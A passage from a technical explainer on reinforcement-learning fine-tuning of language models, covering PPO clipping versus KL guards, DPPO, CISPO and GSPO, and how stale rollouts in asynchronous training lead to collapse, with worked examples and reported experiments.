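| | Ratio above $1+\epsilon$ | Ratio below $1-\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | **No gradient.** The token is already much likelier than before. | Gradient raises the token's probability, back toward the range. |
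| Negative advantage | Gradient lowers the token's probability, back toward the range. | **No gradient.** The token is already much less likely than before. |

Clipping removes the gradient only where following it would move the probability ratio farther from one. If an update has made a bad token more likely or a good one less likely, the full gradient remains and can reverse the change.

Schulman and colleagues compared these options on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without any guard, the average was −0.39 because the score on one task ended far below the random policy's. Clipping scored 0.82 at a setting of 0.2 but only 0.70 at 0.3, while the best adaptive penalty scored 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) attributes the rare use of the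 KL-penalized version to this comparison, but the difference between clipping and a penalty was small compared with the difference between using a guard and using none.

### The guards on the two-token example

In the example with two tokens, the sampling policy writes A with probability 0.4, and the reward is 1 if the tokens differ. The surrogate keeps rising as $p$ increases, although the true reward peaks at $p=0.5$. Each guard stops the optimizer somewhere else:

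| Guard | Best $p$ under the guard | Surrogate estimate | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.720 | 0 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.76 | 0.625 | 0.362 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=1$ | 0.45 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| KL limit of 0.01 per token | 0.47 | 0.508 | 0.498 |
| Clip, $\epsilon=0.2$ | 0.48 | 0.512 | 0.4992 |

With clipping, the probability of A stops rising at 0.48, where its ratio to the old probability reaches 0.48/0.40 = 1.2. Beyond that point, rewarded responses no longer push the probability of A up, but unrewarded responses that contain an A still push it down, and rewarded responses still push B up. With the average reward of 0.48 as baseline, the slope of the objective changes there from +0.4 to −0.22. The true reward at this peak is 0.4992, close to the maximum of 0.5. A fixed penalty coefficient is awkward because $\beta=1$ works well here, but $\beta=0.1$ leaves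 the policy worse than it was before the update.

The clip's good result was partly luck, though. Suppose the engine now draws fresh samples at $p=0.48$. The new surrogate still slopes gently upward and the clip allows another 20%, so the clipped surrogate peaks at $p=0.576$, where the true reward is 0.488, lower than at $p=0.48$. The best policy was only 0.02 away, but the clip's width does not depend on how far the surrogate is accurate. A fixed KL limit overshoots in the same way. In practice, small learning rates also limit the step, usually stopping the optimizer well before the peak.

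### GRPO's KL term does a different job

GRPO's KL penalty measures distance from a fixed reference model, so it limits total drift over a run but does not keep an individual update within the region where the surrogate is accurate.

A KL penalty measured from the reference model can even push the policy the wrong way. Suppose the reference model writes A with probability 0.7 and earlier training has lowered the policy's probability $p$ to 0.4. Raising $p$ towards 0.7 improves the surrogate and also reduces the penalty, because it brings the policy closer to the reference. At $p=0.7$ the penalty is zero, but the true reward has fallen from 0.48 to 0.42. A penalty measured from the sampling policy is zero at 0.4 and grows in both directions, so it resists the move wherever the reference is.

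### Clipping removes an incentive without setting a limit

Researchers began to doubt PPO's clipping soon after PPO appeared. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), by Ilyas and colleagues, reported that deep policy-gradient algorithms often don't behave as their theory predicts, and that the surrogate objective often doesn't match the true reward. Later work traced how a policy can move beyond the limit that clipping is meant to enforce.

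Before the first update on a batch, every ratio is one, so the clip affects no token. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) points out that this update is therefore identical to one on the unclipped surrogate. Its size depends on the learning rate and on how steep the surrogate is, and it can move the policy well outside the clip range before the clip takes effect. If a system makes only one update per batch, as in the *DeepSeekMath* training, and computes the ratios' denominators with the training engine, the clip never acts.

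On later steps, a token outside the range stops contributing a gradient, but its probability keeps changing because all tokens share the same weights and the optimizer follows the average gradient over the batch, as *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* notes. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that a ratio already out of range can move even farther when the overall gradient points in a similar direction to the token's own. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) argues that by zeroing the gradients of out-of-range tokens, PPO removes corrections that could have returned the policy to the trust region. A KL penalty, by contrast, pulls back harder the farther the policy moves.

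Engstrom and Ilyas's group measured the effect of clipping on a simulated humanoid task. The largest ratio in PPO's updates was consistently above the clip's upper edge, but the average KL divergence stayed under control compared with TRPO's limit of 0.07, at least for agents trained with well-chosen settings. With the same clip, the divergence tended to rise during training in a bare version of PPO, but peaked midway and then fell in the standard implementation, which adds reward scaling, a learning-rate schedule and other changes. So clipping can work well as part of a tuned system, but the clip alone does not determine how far the policy moves.

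### A ratio on one token is a poor measure of distance

Total variation is half the average of $|r_t-1|$ over all the tokens the sampler might have drawn. PPO checks $|r_t-1|$ only for the token the sampler drew. That may be good enough for a robot with few possible actions, but a language model chooses from many thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely at any given position.

Qi and colleagues compare two changes in a token's probability. In the first, the probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, so the clip blocks any further increase when the advantage is positive, although only about 1% of the total probability has moved. In the second, which is the earlier example, the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, just above the lower limit of 0.8, so a negative advantage can still push the probability down, although 19% of the total probability has moved.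 The upper limit of 1.2 can never affect a token that starts above about 0.83, because its probability cannot exceed 1.

To see which tokens the clip affects in practice, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and collected the blocked ones at step 50. The most frequent included digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Next" and "Since", which often begin a new step of reasoning. (Ordinary words such as "the" and "in" are on the lists too, and the paper gives no comparison with how common each token is overall.)

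An intervention on Qwen3-1.7B-Base gives better evidence. Qi's group removed the clip only for tokens to which the sampler gave a probability below 0.1, and the model learned substantially faster. When they removed only the upper limit for these tokens, the policy kept more variety in its outputs but learned only slightly faster. When they removed only the lower limit, it learned much faster at first, but the reward later dropped as its outputs lost variety. Removing both limits gave the best combination of speed and stability.

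### Large ratios pass when the advantage is negative

PPO keeps the full gradient when the ratio is high and the advantage is negative, because earlier updates may have wrongly made a bad token more likely. But the gradient is proportional to the ratio, and PPO sets no upper limit on the ratio in this case.

Li and colleagues give the example of a token with probability 0.001 under the sampler and 0.9 under the trainer. (Their paper prints the two probabilities in reverse, which would give a ratio of about 0.001.) The ratio is 900, so in a response with an advantage of −0.58, this token gets a weight of −522, while a token whose probability has not changed gets −0.58. A strong correction would make sense if training really had raised the probability this much, but Li and colleagues are concerned with cases where the gap comes from numerical differences between the sampling and training engines.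 In those cases, the policy takes a huge step to correct a change that training never made. They mention mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, so a tiny rounding difference can change which ones are used.

### Alternatives to PPO's clip

DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, sets the clip's upper and lower limits separately and raises the upper one, a change known as Clip-Higher. Typical settings are 0.2 for the lower limit and 0.28 for the upper. This gives unlikely tokens only slightly more room to rise. A token with probability 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012 before its gradient vanishes.

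CISPO, introduced with the MiniMax-M1 model, clips each token's weight but keeps its gradient. A token whose ratio exceeds the cap is weighted as if its ratio were at the cap, so a ratio of 900 cannot dominate a batch. Unlikely but useful tokens no longer drop out of the update. However, CISPO has no trust region, because clipping never stops a token's gradient.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), also from 2025, replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole response, scaled for length:

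$$s(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and GSPO clips the response as a whole. The exponent prevents the extreme values seen earlier. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, $s$ is 1.01 instead of 21,000. The exponent also dilutes outliers. One token with a ratio of 900 among 999 unchanged ones gives $s\approx1.007$, so a range as wide as PPO's would not clip the response.

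Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), the method of Qi and colleagues, keeps PPO's one-sided logic and changes the measure of distance. It multiplies each token's term in the surrogate by a mask,

$$M_t=\begin{cases}0,&D_t>\delta\ \text{and}\ \big(\hat A_t>0,\ r_t>1\ \ \text{or}\ \ \hat A_t<0,\ r_t<1\big),\\1,&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $D_t$ is the divergence between the two policies' whole next-token distributions. Storing those distributions for every position would take too much memory, so DPPO normally uses a binary approximation that treats the vocabulary as two items, the sampled token and everything else. The total variation then becomes

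$$D_t^{\text{bin}}=\left|\mu(y_t\mid s_t)-\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\right|.$$

This never exceeds the true total variation, but it can miss changes because it is zero whenever probability moves among the other tokens and the sampled token's probability stays the same. Qi and colleagues also tried tracking the 20 most likely tokens individually, with about the same results.

For the three token changes above, the two rules give these outcomes:

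| Sampler → trainer | Advantage | Ratio | PPO clip at 0.2 | $D_t^{\text{bin}}$ | DPPO at $\delta=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 → 0.01 | positive | 100 | blocks | 0.0099 | allows |
| 0.99 → 0.80 | negative | 0.81 | allows | 0.19 | blocks |
| 0.001 → 0.9 | negative | 900 | allows | 0.899 | allows |

DPPO reverses PPO's decision in the first two rows. It keeps PPO's decision in the last row because it never blocks a gradient that moves the ratio toward one. DPPO's decision in the middle row depends on the threshold. Qi and colleagues set it to 0.2 for most of their larger experiments, and at that value DPPO also allows the fall from 0.99 to 0.80.

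### A test on 1,460 solvable problems

Qi and colleagues tested whether training needs a guard even at the small learning rates common for language models, often around one millionth. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and 1,460 problems from the MATH collection that the model could already solve some of the time. A stable algorithm should eventually reach 100% accuracy on such a set, so a failure points to the algorithm rather than the difficulty of the problems. Each round used 64 problems, eight responses per problem, and four gradient steps. They ran everything in BFloat16, a low-precision number format, to make numerical instabilities easier to see.

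Plain importance weighting and CISPO with a cap of 3 had no trust region. In both, the gap between the training and inference probabilities grew until performance collapsed, and CISPO collapsed sooner. A low learning rate was not enough to keep these runs stable. DPPO kept the gap small and reached nearly perfect reward.

The group then looked for the smallest guard that would rescue plain importance weighting. They blocked a token's gradient only if the advantage was negative and the token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5 from the sampler's value. This stabilized training, but a threshold of 0.8 did not prevent collapse. At most 0.5% of updates met the 0.5 criterion, so a very small share of the data caused the instability. Qi and colleagues suggest that heavily penalizing tokens to which the model assigns high probability can damage its existing knowledge.

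All of these harmful updates were on negative samples because the group assumed that updates on positive samples are usually safe and did not count or block them. The mask's success still shows that blocking the harmful updates on negative samples was enough in this setting.

The experiment is good evidence that training needs a guard and that a very loose one can suffice, but it does not show that PPO's clip lets the most harmful updates through. If a token's probability falls by at least 0.5, its ratio is at most 0.5, because the starting probability cannot exceed one. An ordinary clip at 0.2, measured from the sampling policy, would therefore block every one of these updates.

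The stronger evidence for replacing the clip comes from the larger runs, which used about 13,000 mathematics problems and models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. In all five configurations, DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores than GRPO with a raised upper clip. GRPO collapsed in one configuration and CISPO in another. DPPO also gave similar results for total-variation thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20, while GRPO was more sensitive to its upper clip limit. These comparisons come from the group that designed DPPO, but they cover several models and training setups.

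Qi and colleagues also trained models on open-ended conversation, using a learned reward model because there is no checker. DPPO raised the reward faster than GRPO on both Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In one Qwen run, the reward at step 150 was 51.3 for DPPO and 36.7 for GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test that compares a model's answers with a baseline's, the length-adjusted win rate at that step was 80.9% for DPPO and 77.1% for GRPO, up from 59.4% before training. DPPO's reward reached 70.3 by step 450, but the later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval. The better guard for the surrogate objective helped raise the learned reward but did not stop the policy from exploiting that reward's flaws.

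### Is clipping a trust region or a regularizer?

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that GRPO works on old samples because clipping acts as regularization, which keeps each update small wherever the data came from. They also argue that the importance weights hardly matter. In the usual account, the weights correct for the age of the data and clipping keeps that correction reliable.

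Their argument begins with an objective that rewards good responses and penalizes KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_k$, with strength $\tau$. The best policy $\pi^*$ for that objective satisfies, for every pair of responses to a prompt,

$$R_1-\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_k(y_1\mid x)}=R_2-\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_k(y_2\mid x)}.$$

This holds whichever policy wrote the responses. One can therefore train by reducing the squared difference between the two sides over all pairs in a group. At the first gradient step, the policy is still $\pi_k$, both logarithms are zero, and the step simplifies to

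$$\Delta\theta\ \propto\ \sum_i\left(R_i-\bar R\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward. That is REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient methods, with a group baseline. It contains no importance ratio, and the derivation never assumed that the samples were fresh.

The derivation does not guarantee a good step, and the paper gives a small counterexample. Three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the old policy chose them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.58, so the pushes on the three actions are −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. The second action gets the largest push because it is common in the data, and a policy that keeps training on those samples settles on it instead of the best action. The updates therefore have to be bounded, and Yao and Chen's group use clipping to do this.

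The experiments used GSM8K and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, without GRPO's KL penalty against a reference model. In one setting, the trainer copied its weights to the sampler every 20 gradient steps; in another, each batch arrived ten steps late. With the clip at 0.2, training went almost identically with and without importance weights. REINFORCE without a clip collapsed. Widening the clip to 0.6 below and 2.0 above, without importance weights, sped up learning in both settings and did not destabilize it. When all the data came from the initial model, the wider clip sped up learning but made it less stable.

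The two groups' results are fairly consistent. Qi and colleagues found that training collapsed with importance weights but no guard, and Yao, Chen and colleagues found that it also collapsed with neither. A clip kept training stable with or without the weights. In these experiments, then, the guard matters more than the weighting, and its exact width matters less than trust-region theory would suggest. A lower clipping range of 0.6 lets a token's probability fall from 0.9 to 0.36 before its gradient stops, which is roughly as permissive as the loose mask that rescued the 1,460-problem run.

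But the near-identical curves are weaker evidence against importance weighting than they look. With a clip at 0.2, most of the tokens that still contribute have ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, so removing the weights changes little. The main exceptions are the tokens that PPO leaves unclipped by design, such as the one with a ratio of 900. Dropping the weights would help there, since the token would count once instead of 900 times. Separating the two explanations would require comparing weighted and unweighted training under a wide clip, where the weights can be far from one.

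Qi and colleagues also found that the same guard failed when it limited distance from the old policy as recomputed by the training engine, instead of from the policy that sampled the tokens. If clipping only had to keep each update small, either reference should have worked, because both policies have the same weights. Regularization explains why a loose clip can be enough, but not why distance from the sampling policy matters so much.

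## Stale rollouts

A rollout's staleness depends on its lag (the number of updates between the weights that generated it and the current weights) and on how far each update moves the weights. A system could avoid lag by drawing new samples after every update, but many large systems allow some lag because this speeds up training.

### Where the lag comes from

When a system makes 16 updates after one round of sampling, the first update has a lag of zero and the last has a lag of 15. The engine then loads the new weights and the lag returns to zero. In asynchronous systems, the trainer may make many updates before the engine finishes a long response, so long responses tend to be the most stale.

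*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) calls changing the weights in the middle of a response an in-flight weight update. The engine pauses briefly, receives the new weights and continues every unfinished response from where it stopped. A long response may then contain tokens from dozens of model versions, with the largest lag at the beginning and almost none at the end.

A response generated across a weight update still has a well-defined sampling policy. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove in *AReaL* that switching weights partway is equivalent to sampling the whole response from one combined policy, which uses each version's probabilities for the tokens that version drew. The importance ratio of the trained policy to this combined policy therefore still makes sense, provided that the engine records each token's probability when it draws the token.

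At each weight update, AReaL discards the engine's stored calculations for earlier tokens and recomputes them with the new weights. PipelineRL keeps them to save time, and Piché and colleagues found that this increased the KL divergence from fresh sampling only slightly.

### Why developers accept stale data

Piché and colleagues write the speed of learning as a product. With $R$ for reward, $n$ for the number of samples and $t$ for time,

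$$\frac{\Delta R}{\Delta t}=\frac{\Delta R}{\Delta n}\times\frac{\Delta n}{\Delta t}.$$

Training on stale data can provide many more samples per second, though fresh data gives the most reward per sample. GPUs generate text efficiently only when they work on many responses at once. For a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 GPU, throughput rose almost linearly with the number of simultaneous responses, up to 128. Toward the end of a synchronous round, each GPU has only a few long responses left, and adding GPUs makes this worse because each gets fewer responses.

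In a simulation with 128 processors, Piché and colleagues found that 44 processors running full batches could generate almost as much text as all 128 could when they alternated between generation and training. The other 84 could then train continuously, which made the system up to 1.57 times faster for the same maximum lag.

Fu and colleagues compared AReaL with its own synchronous mode on mathematics and programming:

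| Model size | Test | Score, synchronous | Score, asynchronous | Hours, synchronous | Hours, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | AIME24 | 42.0 | 42.2 | 41.0 | 14.8 |
| 7B | AIME24 | 63.0 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 |
| 14B | LiveCodeBench | 56.7 | 58.1 | 48.8 | 21.9 |
| 32B | LiveCodeBench | 61.2 | 61.0 | 51.1 | 31.1 |

The scores are nearly the same, and the time savings are large. The headline speedup of 2.77 times comes from the smallest model. The same run was about 2.3 times faster than verl.

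PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional schedule with 32 updates per round of sampling, although Piché and colleagues estimated the conventional system's throughput instead of running it at full scale. Lengthening the conventional rounds could not close the gap, because learning was already slower and less stable with 32 updates per round than with 8 or 16, and it diverged with 64.

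In-flight updates also kept most of the data fresher than the maximum lag suggests. Some tokens in PipelineRL were more than 50,000 samples old, or about 49 updates at 1,024 responses per update, but the effective sample size was similar to that of a conventional schedule with only 8 updates per round. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that PipelineRL was consistently better than alternating between generation and training, and that it both sped up training and raised the level at which performance plateaued.

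### The feedback loop

Suppose the sampling policy gives a bad token a probability of 0.20 at some prefix, and training has since lowered the current policy's probability to 0.05. The token appears about 200 times in 1,000 stale samples at that prefix but would appear about 50 times in fresh ones, so an uncorrected update pushes it down four times as often as it should. The extra pushes widen the gap between the two policies, and the next 1,000 samples from the same sampler still contain the token about 200 times.

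Stale data has the opposite effect on a good token. If the token's probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.20, it appears too rarely in the stale data, so training raises its probability less than fresh data would. Staleness therefore exaggerates some changes in probability and dampens others. Weighting by the importance ratio corrects a token's count, since 200 appearances with a weight of 0.25 count as 50, but it doesn't correct the mix of prefixes, which also came from the old policy.

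Li, Zhou and Lan describe the loop with a simple recursion. Let $\Delta_k$ be the total change in the weights after $k$ updates since the sampler last received new ones, $\eta$ the learning rate, $g_k$ the gradient that fresh samples would give, and $b_k$ the bias that remains after any correction. Then

$$\Delta_{k+1}=\Delta_k+\eta\,(g_k+b_k),\qquad b_k\approx-M\Delta_k.$$

The matrix $M$ depends on the data and on the correction. Along an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each update multiplies the existing movement by $1-\eta\lambda$ before adding the new gradient. If $\eta\lambda=-0.05$ and each new gradient adds one unit, 40 updates move the weights 121 units instead of 40. If $\eta\lambda=+0.05$, the bias opposes the movement and they move only 17 units.

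To measure the bias, Li, Zhou and Lan trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 updates on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, while the sampler kept its initial weights. They compared each gradient with one computed from fresh samples, and measured noise as the difference between two independent fresh gradients. With score centering, a correction that subtracts the sampler's average gradient direction at each prefix, the remaining bias grew linearly with the distance the weights had moved, reaching 2.5 times the gradient noise by step 40. With importance weighting, the bias stayed within the noise.

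Other measurements from these runs also fit the loop. At step 20 under score centering, the average log-ratio of the trained policy to the sampling policy was −0.66 on tokens with negative advantage and −0.37 on tokens with positive advantage. Importance weighting removed this difference. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) also traces the failure of strongly off-policy GRPO to drift in the later parts of responses with negative advantage.

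Li, Zhou and Lan also halved the learning rate and found that the movement of the weights depended only on the learning rate times the number of updates. Score centering moved the weights more than importance weighting did, and part of the extra movement grew with the square of this product, as expected from a feedback loop. A constant bias would add only movement that grew linearly with the product.

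The theory is less successful at predicting the bias itself, so the evidence for this formula for $M$ is weaker than the evidence for a loop. Up to step 20, the cosine similarity between the predicted and measured directions reached 0.55, compared with 0.07 for noise, but at step 20 the predicted size was more than 100 times too large. Replacing the linear approximation with exact weights brought the predicted size within a factor of eight of the measured size but reduced the cosine similarity to 0.28.

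Without correction, training on stale samples can leave a model much worse than it was before training. After 40 updates with an ordinary policy gradient, a model trained on stale samples solved 0.2% of test problems, compared with 46.5% for one trained on fresh samples and 8.2% for the untrained model.

Song and colleagues show that GRPO's group comparison can also strengthen the loop. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. When the sampler solves a problem 10% of the time and the trained policy now solves it 30% of the time, that deviation is about 0.30 for the old policy and 0.46 for the new one, so the stale samples make the update about 1.5 times too large. The effect reverses above a success rate of one half and disappears for groups of two or three responses, so it doesn't establish that staleness reinforces movement overall.

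### Two scaling laws for collapse

Song and colleagues measured how much staleness ordinary GRPO tolerates. They copied the trainer's weights to the sampler every $S$ updates and held the learning rate $\eta$ constant. The lag rose from zero to $S-1$ updates within each interval and averaged $(S-1)/2$. Every update used a new batch of 256 prompts with eight responses each, and GRPO's clip at 0.2 was the only protection against stale data.

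They trained Llama-3.2-1B and 3B on 7,500 MATH problems with every combination of three intervals and four learning rates. They also trained Qwen3-8B on a different set of math problems, at interval 16 only. The table gives the number of updates before collapse. The two Llama models had identical results.

| Model and interval | $\eta=10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
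| Llama, $S=8$ | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| Llama, $S=16$ | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| Llama, $S=32$ | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |
| Qwen3-8B, $S=16$ | 64 | 128 | 320 | stable |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product $S\eta$. Every run with $S\eta \le 1.6\times10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run with $S\eta \ge 3.2\times10^{-6}$ collapsed. Longer tests of the 3B model at interval 32 narrowed the boundary to between $2.56\times10^{-6}$ and $3.2\times10^{-6}$. The largest stable learning rate is therefore roughly proportional to $1/S$.

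Among the runs that did collapse, the number of updates before collapse was proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The product of the two was $3.2\times10^{-5}$ in the Llama runs, whatever the interval, and $6.4\times10^{-5}$ for Qwen3-8B. Song and colleagues treat this cumulative learning rate as a budget that an unstable run uses up before it fails.

The recorded collapse times are too coarse to show that the intervals agree exactly. Song and colleagues date a collapse by the first copy of the weights that performs badly, so they can only record it at multiples of $S$. At $\eta=10^{-6}$, a recorded time of 32 means a failure between updates 24 and 32 for interval 8, but anywhere in the first 32 updates for interval 32. A longer interval could therefore have caused a much earlier failure without changing the table. The times at lower learning rates are proportionally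 more precise because each covers several copies of the weights.

Song and colleagues ran most configurations only once. But for the 3B model at interval 32, they repeated all four learning rates with three random seeds and recorded the same collapse times.

### Collapse as drift out of a valid region

Song and colleagues explain the stability boundary with a feedback model. Some of the weights begin to move in a common direction, and a number $s$ between 0 and 1 measures how consistently they do so. Stale gradients reinforce the movement, with a strength $\gamma$ proportional to the average lag times the learning rate. From one copy of the weights to the next,

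$$s_{n+1}=\Phi(\gamma s_n),\qquad \gamma\propto\frac{S-1}{2}\,\eta.$$

The function $\Phi$ rises with its input but stays below one, because Adam-type optimizers scale each weight's gradient by its recent size. The common movement can sustain itself only when $\gamma$ is above a threshold, and otherwise dies out. A fixed threshold for $\gamma$ corresponds to a fixed value of $(S-1)\eta$, which is close to the constant product in the experiments.

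The model then treats the surrogate as reliable within a distance $R$ of the initial weights. If the weights drift in a steady direction at speed $v$ per unit of cumulative learning rate, they leave this region after $t$ updates, where

$$\eta t\approx\frac{R}{v}.$$

The interval $S$ drops out as long as $v$ has reached its maximum. Halving the learning rate then doubles the time to collapse.

This explanation assumes that stale gradients reinforce the drift on balance, and that the drift keeps its direction even though the lag returns to zero each time the weights are copied. It also assumes that the maximum speed and the distance to the edge are about the same for different intervals, and that collapse coincides with leaving the region. Song and colleagues measured rewards, collapse times and the similarity of successive gradients, but not how far or in which direction the weights had moved.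 The collapse times determine only the ratio $R/v$. Li, Zhou and Lan's experiments support the claim that bias grows with movement, but they used a different optimizer and did not test a fixed boundary.

A trust region is centred on the sampling policy, not on the initial weights. When the sampler receives new weights, staleness falls to zero and the surrogate is accurate near those weights, however far they are from the initial ones. Trust-region theory therefore does not justify a boundary at a fixed distance from the initial weights.

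The collapse times also limit which feedback functions are possible. One example in the paper is $\Phi(r)=r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, which has a threshold of $\gamma=1$ and a drift that settles at $s=\sqrt{1-1/\gamma^2}$. The 3B run at interval 32 and $\eta=10^{-7}$ was at most 25% above the threshold, so its $s$ would be at most 0.6. For the run at interval 8 and $\eta=10^{-6}$, $s$ would be about 0.9. With this function, the first run should have needed at least 1.5 times as much cumulative learning rate to collapse as the second, but the recorded times allow a ratio of at most 1.33. If the model is right, the drift must jump to nearly full speed as soon as a run crosses the threshold. Song and colleagues show that some feedback functions would produce such a jump, but they have no evidence that it happened in their runs.

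The two scaling laws do not depend on this explanation and are useful without it.

### Choosing an interval and a learning rate

Suppose a team finds that interval 16 tolerates a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ in its setup. To keep the product constant, interval 64 needs about a quarter of that rate, or $2.5\times10^{-7}$. (Using the average lag instead of the interval gives 15/63 of it, or $2.4\times10^{-7}$.)

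The starting figure is hypothetical. Training at interval 16 with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ collapsed for all three of Song and colleagues' models. For their 3B model, the highest stable product of interval and learning rate was $2.56\times10^{-6}$, or a learning rate of $4\times10^{-8}$ at interval 64.

Other setups can tolerate a much larger product of learning rate and updates per round. Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with 16 updates per round, and it learned as well per sample as it did with 8. The product, $1.6\times10^{-5}$, is five times the one at which the Llama models collapsed. The Qwen setup differed in the model, the data and the algorithm, which weighted tokens by importance ratios capped at 5, so we can't tell from this comparison why it tolerated more. Each team therefore has to find the limit for its own setup.

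A lower learning rate may only postpone collapse. For the 3B model at interval 32, cutting the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320. Both runs collapsed at the same cumulative learning rate. With the rate another fifth lower, at $8\times10^{-8}$, the run reached that cumulative learning rate at update 400 but lasted about 1,400 updates without collapsing.

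A trial therefore has to run well past the point where an unstable run would fail. If the hypothetical team saw a collapse after 100 updates at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, its budget would be $100\times2\times10^{-6}=2\times10^{-4}$. At $2.5\times10^{-7}$, an unstable run would last about 800 updates, so the team could not conclude from 500 good updates that the new setting was stable.

### Limiting the lag

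AReaL limits staleness by controlling how many responses the inference engine may start. If $N$ is the number of responses requested so far, $B$ the number in a training batch, $i$ the current version of the weights and $m$ the maximum lag, each new request must satisfy

$$\left\lfloor\frac{N-1}{B}\right\rfloor\le i+m.$$

When the engine gets too far ahead, it has to wait for the trainer. The trainer also uses the oldest responses first, and each only once. Setting a very small limit on how far ahead the engine can get wastes hardware, because a few long responses can hold up all new requests.

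Fu and colleagues normally set the staleness limit to 8 for mathematics and 4 for programming. To test the limit's effect, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ordinary PPO and with a version that clips relative to a more recent policy. Without staleness, the model scored 42.0 on AIME24.

| Maximum lag | Ordinary PPO | Clip measured from a recent policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
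| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With the modified PPO, a lag of up to 8 lowered the score on this test by at most one point, but removing the limit on lag lowered it by about five. Ordinary PPO already did much worse at a lag of 4. It scored lower at 4 than at 8 or 16 on all four mathematics tests, so that run may have broken down for a reason other than lag, and the exact order of the scores means little.

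*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found no difference between lag limits of 4 and 8 in PipelineRL. But these numbers don't transfer directly between systems. AReaL measures lag in training steps, each of which contains several updates. The learning rate also matters, since a lag of 8 at a high learning rate can produce a larger policy gap than a lag of 32 at a low one.

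### M2PO and VCPO

Staleness also makes the clip discard more tokens. *BAPO* (2025) found this under GRPO, and also found that the model's outputs lost variety faster and training became less stable as rollouts became staler. Removing the trust region does not solve the problem, because runs without one improve at first and later collapse (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, *Prosperity before Collapse*, 2025).

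M2PO limits the second moment of the ratios over a whole batch. In Li, Zhou and Lan's implementation, the trainer masks tokens until the mean squared log-ratio is at most 0.04. The limit has to use the logarithm because the squared ratio itself would average at least one. A value of 0.04 corresponds to a typical log-ratio of ±0.2, or a ratio of about 0.82 or 1.22.

Suppose 990 tokens in a batch have a log-ratio of 0.1 and ten have a log-ratio of 2. The average squared log-ratio is 0.0499, and masking three of the ten outliers reduces it to 0.038. PPO's clip would block all ten if they had positive advantages. M2PO can therefore keep more of a stale batch, but it lets some large ratios through as long as the batch average is low.

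Other groups have reported conflicting results for M2PO. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), M2PO averaged 56.9% over seven tests in the most off-policy setting with Qwen3-8B-Base, only 1.4 points below the paper's own method. But when Li, Zhou and Lan trained Qwen3-8B for 40 updates with a sampler that kept its initial weights, M2PO ended at zero accuracy. On Qwen3-1.7B with a maximum lag of four, it ended at 23.8%, below the untrained model's 33.4%. Li, Zhou and Lan have a competing method and ran each test only once, but their results are bad enough to show that a limit of 0.04 isn't safe in every setting.

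VCPO, which Huang and colleagues introduced in *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), adjusts the learning rate instead. In the version that Li, Zhou and Lan tested, each response has a weight $w$ equal to the product of its token ratios, capped at 8, and the learning rate becomes

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}}.$$

If the weights average one, this is the original learning rate times the square root of the effective sample size, so an effective sample size of 0.25 halves the learning rate. Updates become smaller when a few responses dominate the batch, which is also when the gradient is noisiest.

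In the Qwen3-8B test, VCPO reached 42.6%, compared with 35.4% for the untrained model and 55.3% for training on fresh samples. It avoided M2PO's failure, but ordinary token-level importance weighting did better, at 51.0%. Forty updates are too few to show whether VCPO prevents collapse or only delays it. Smaller updates slow the growth of the gap, but it remains until the sampler receives new weights.

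## Numerical mismatch between inference and training engines

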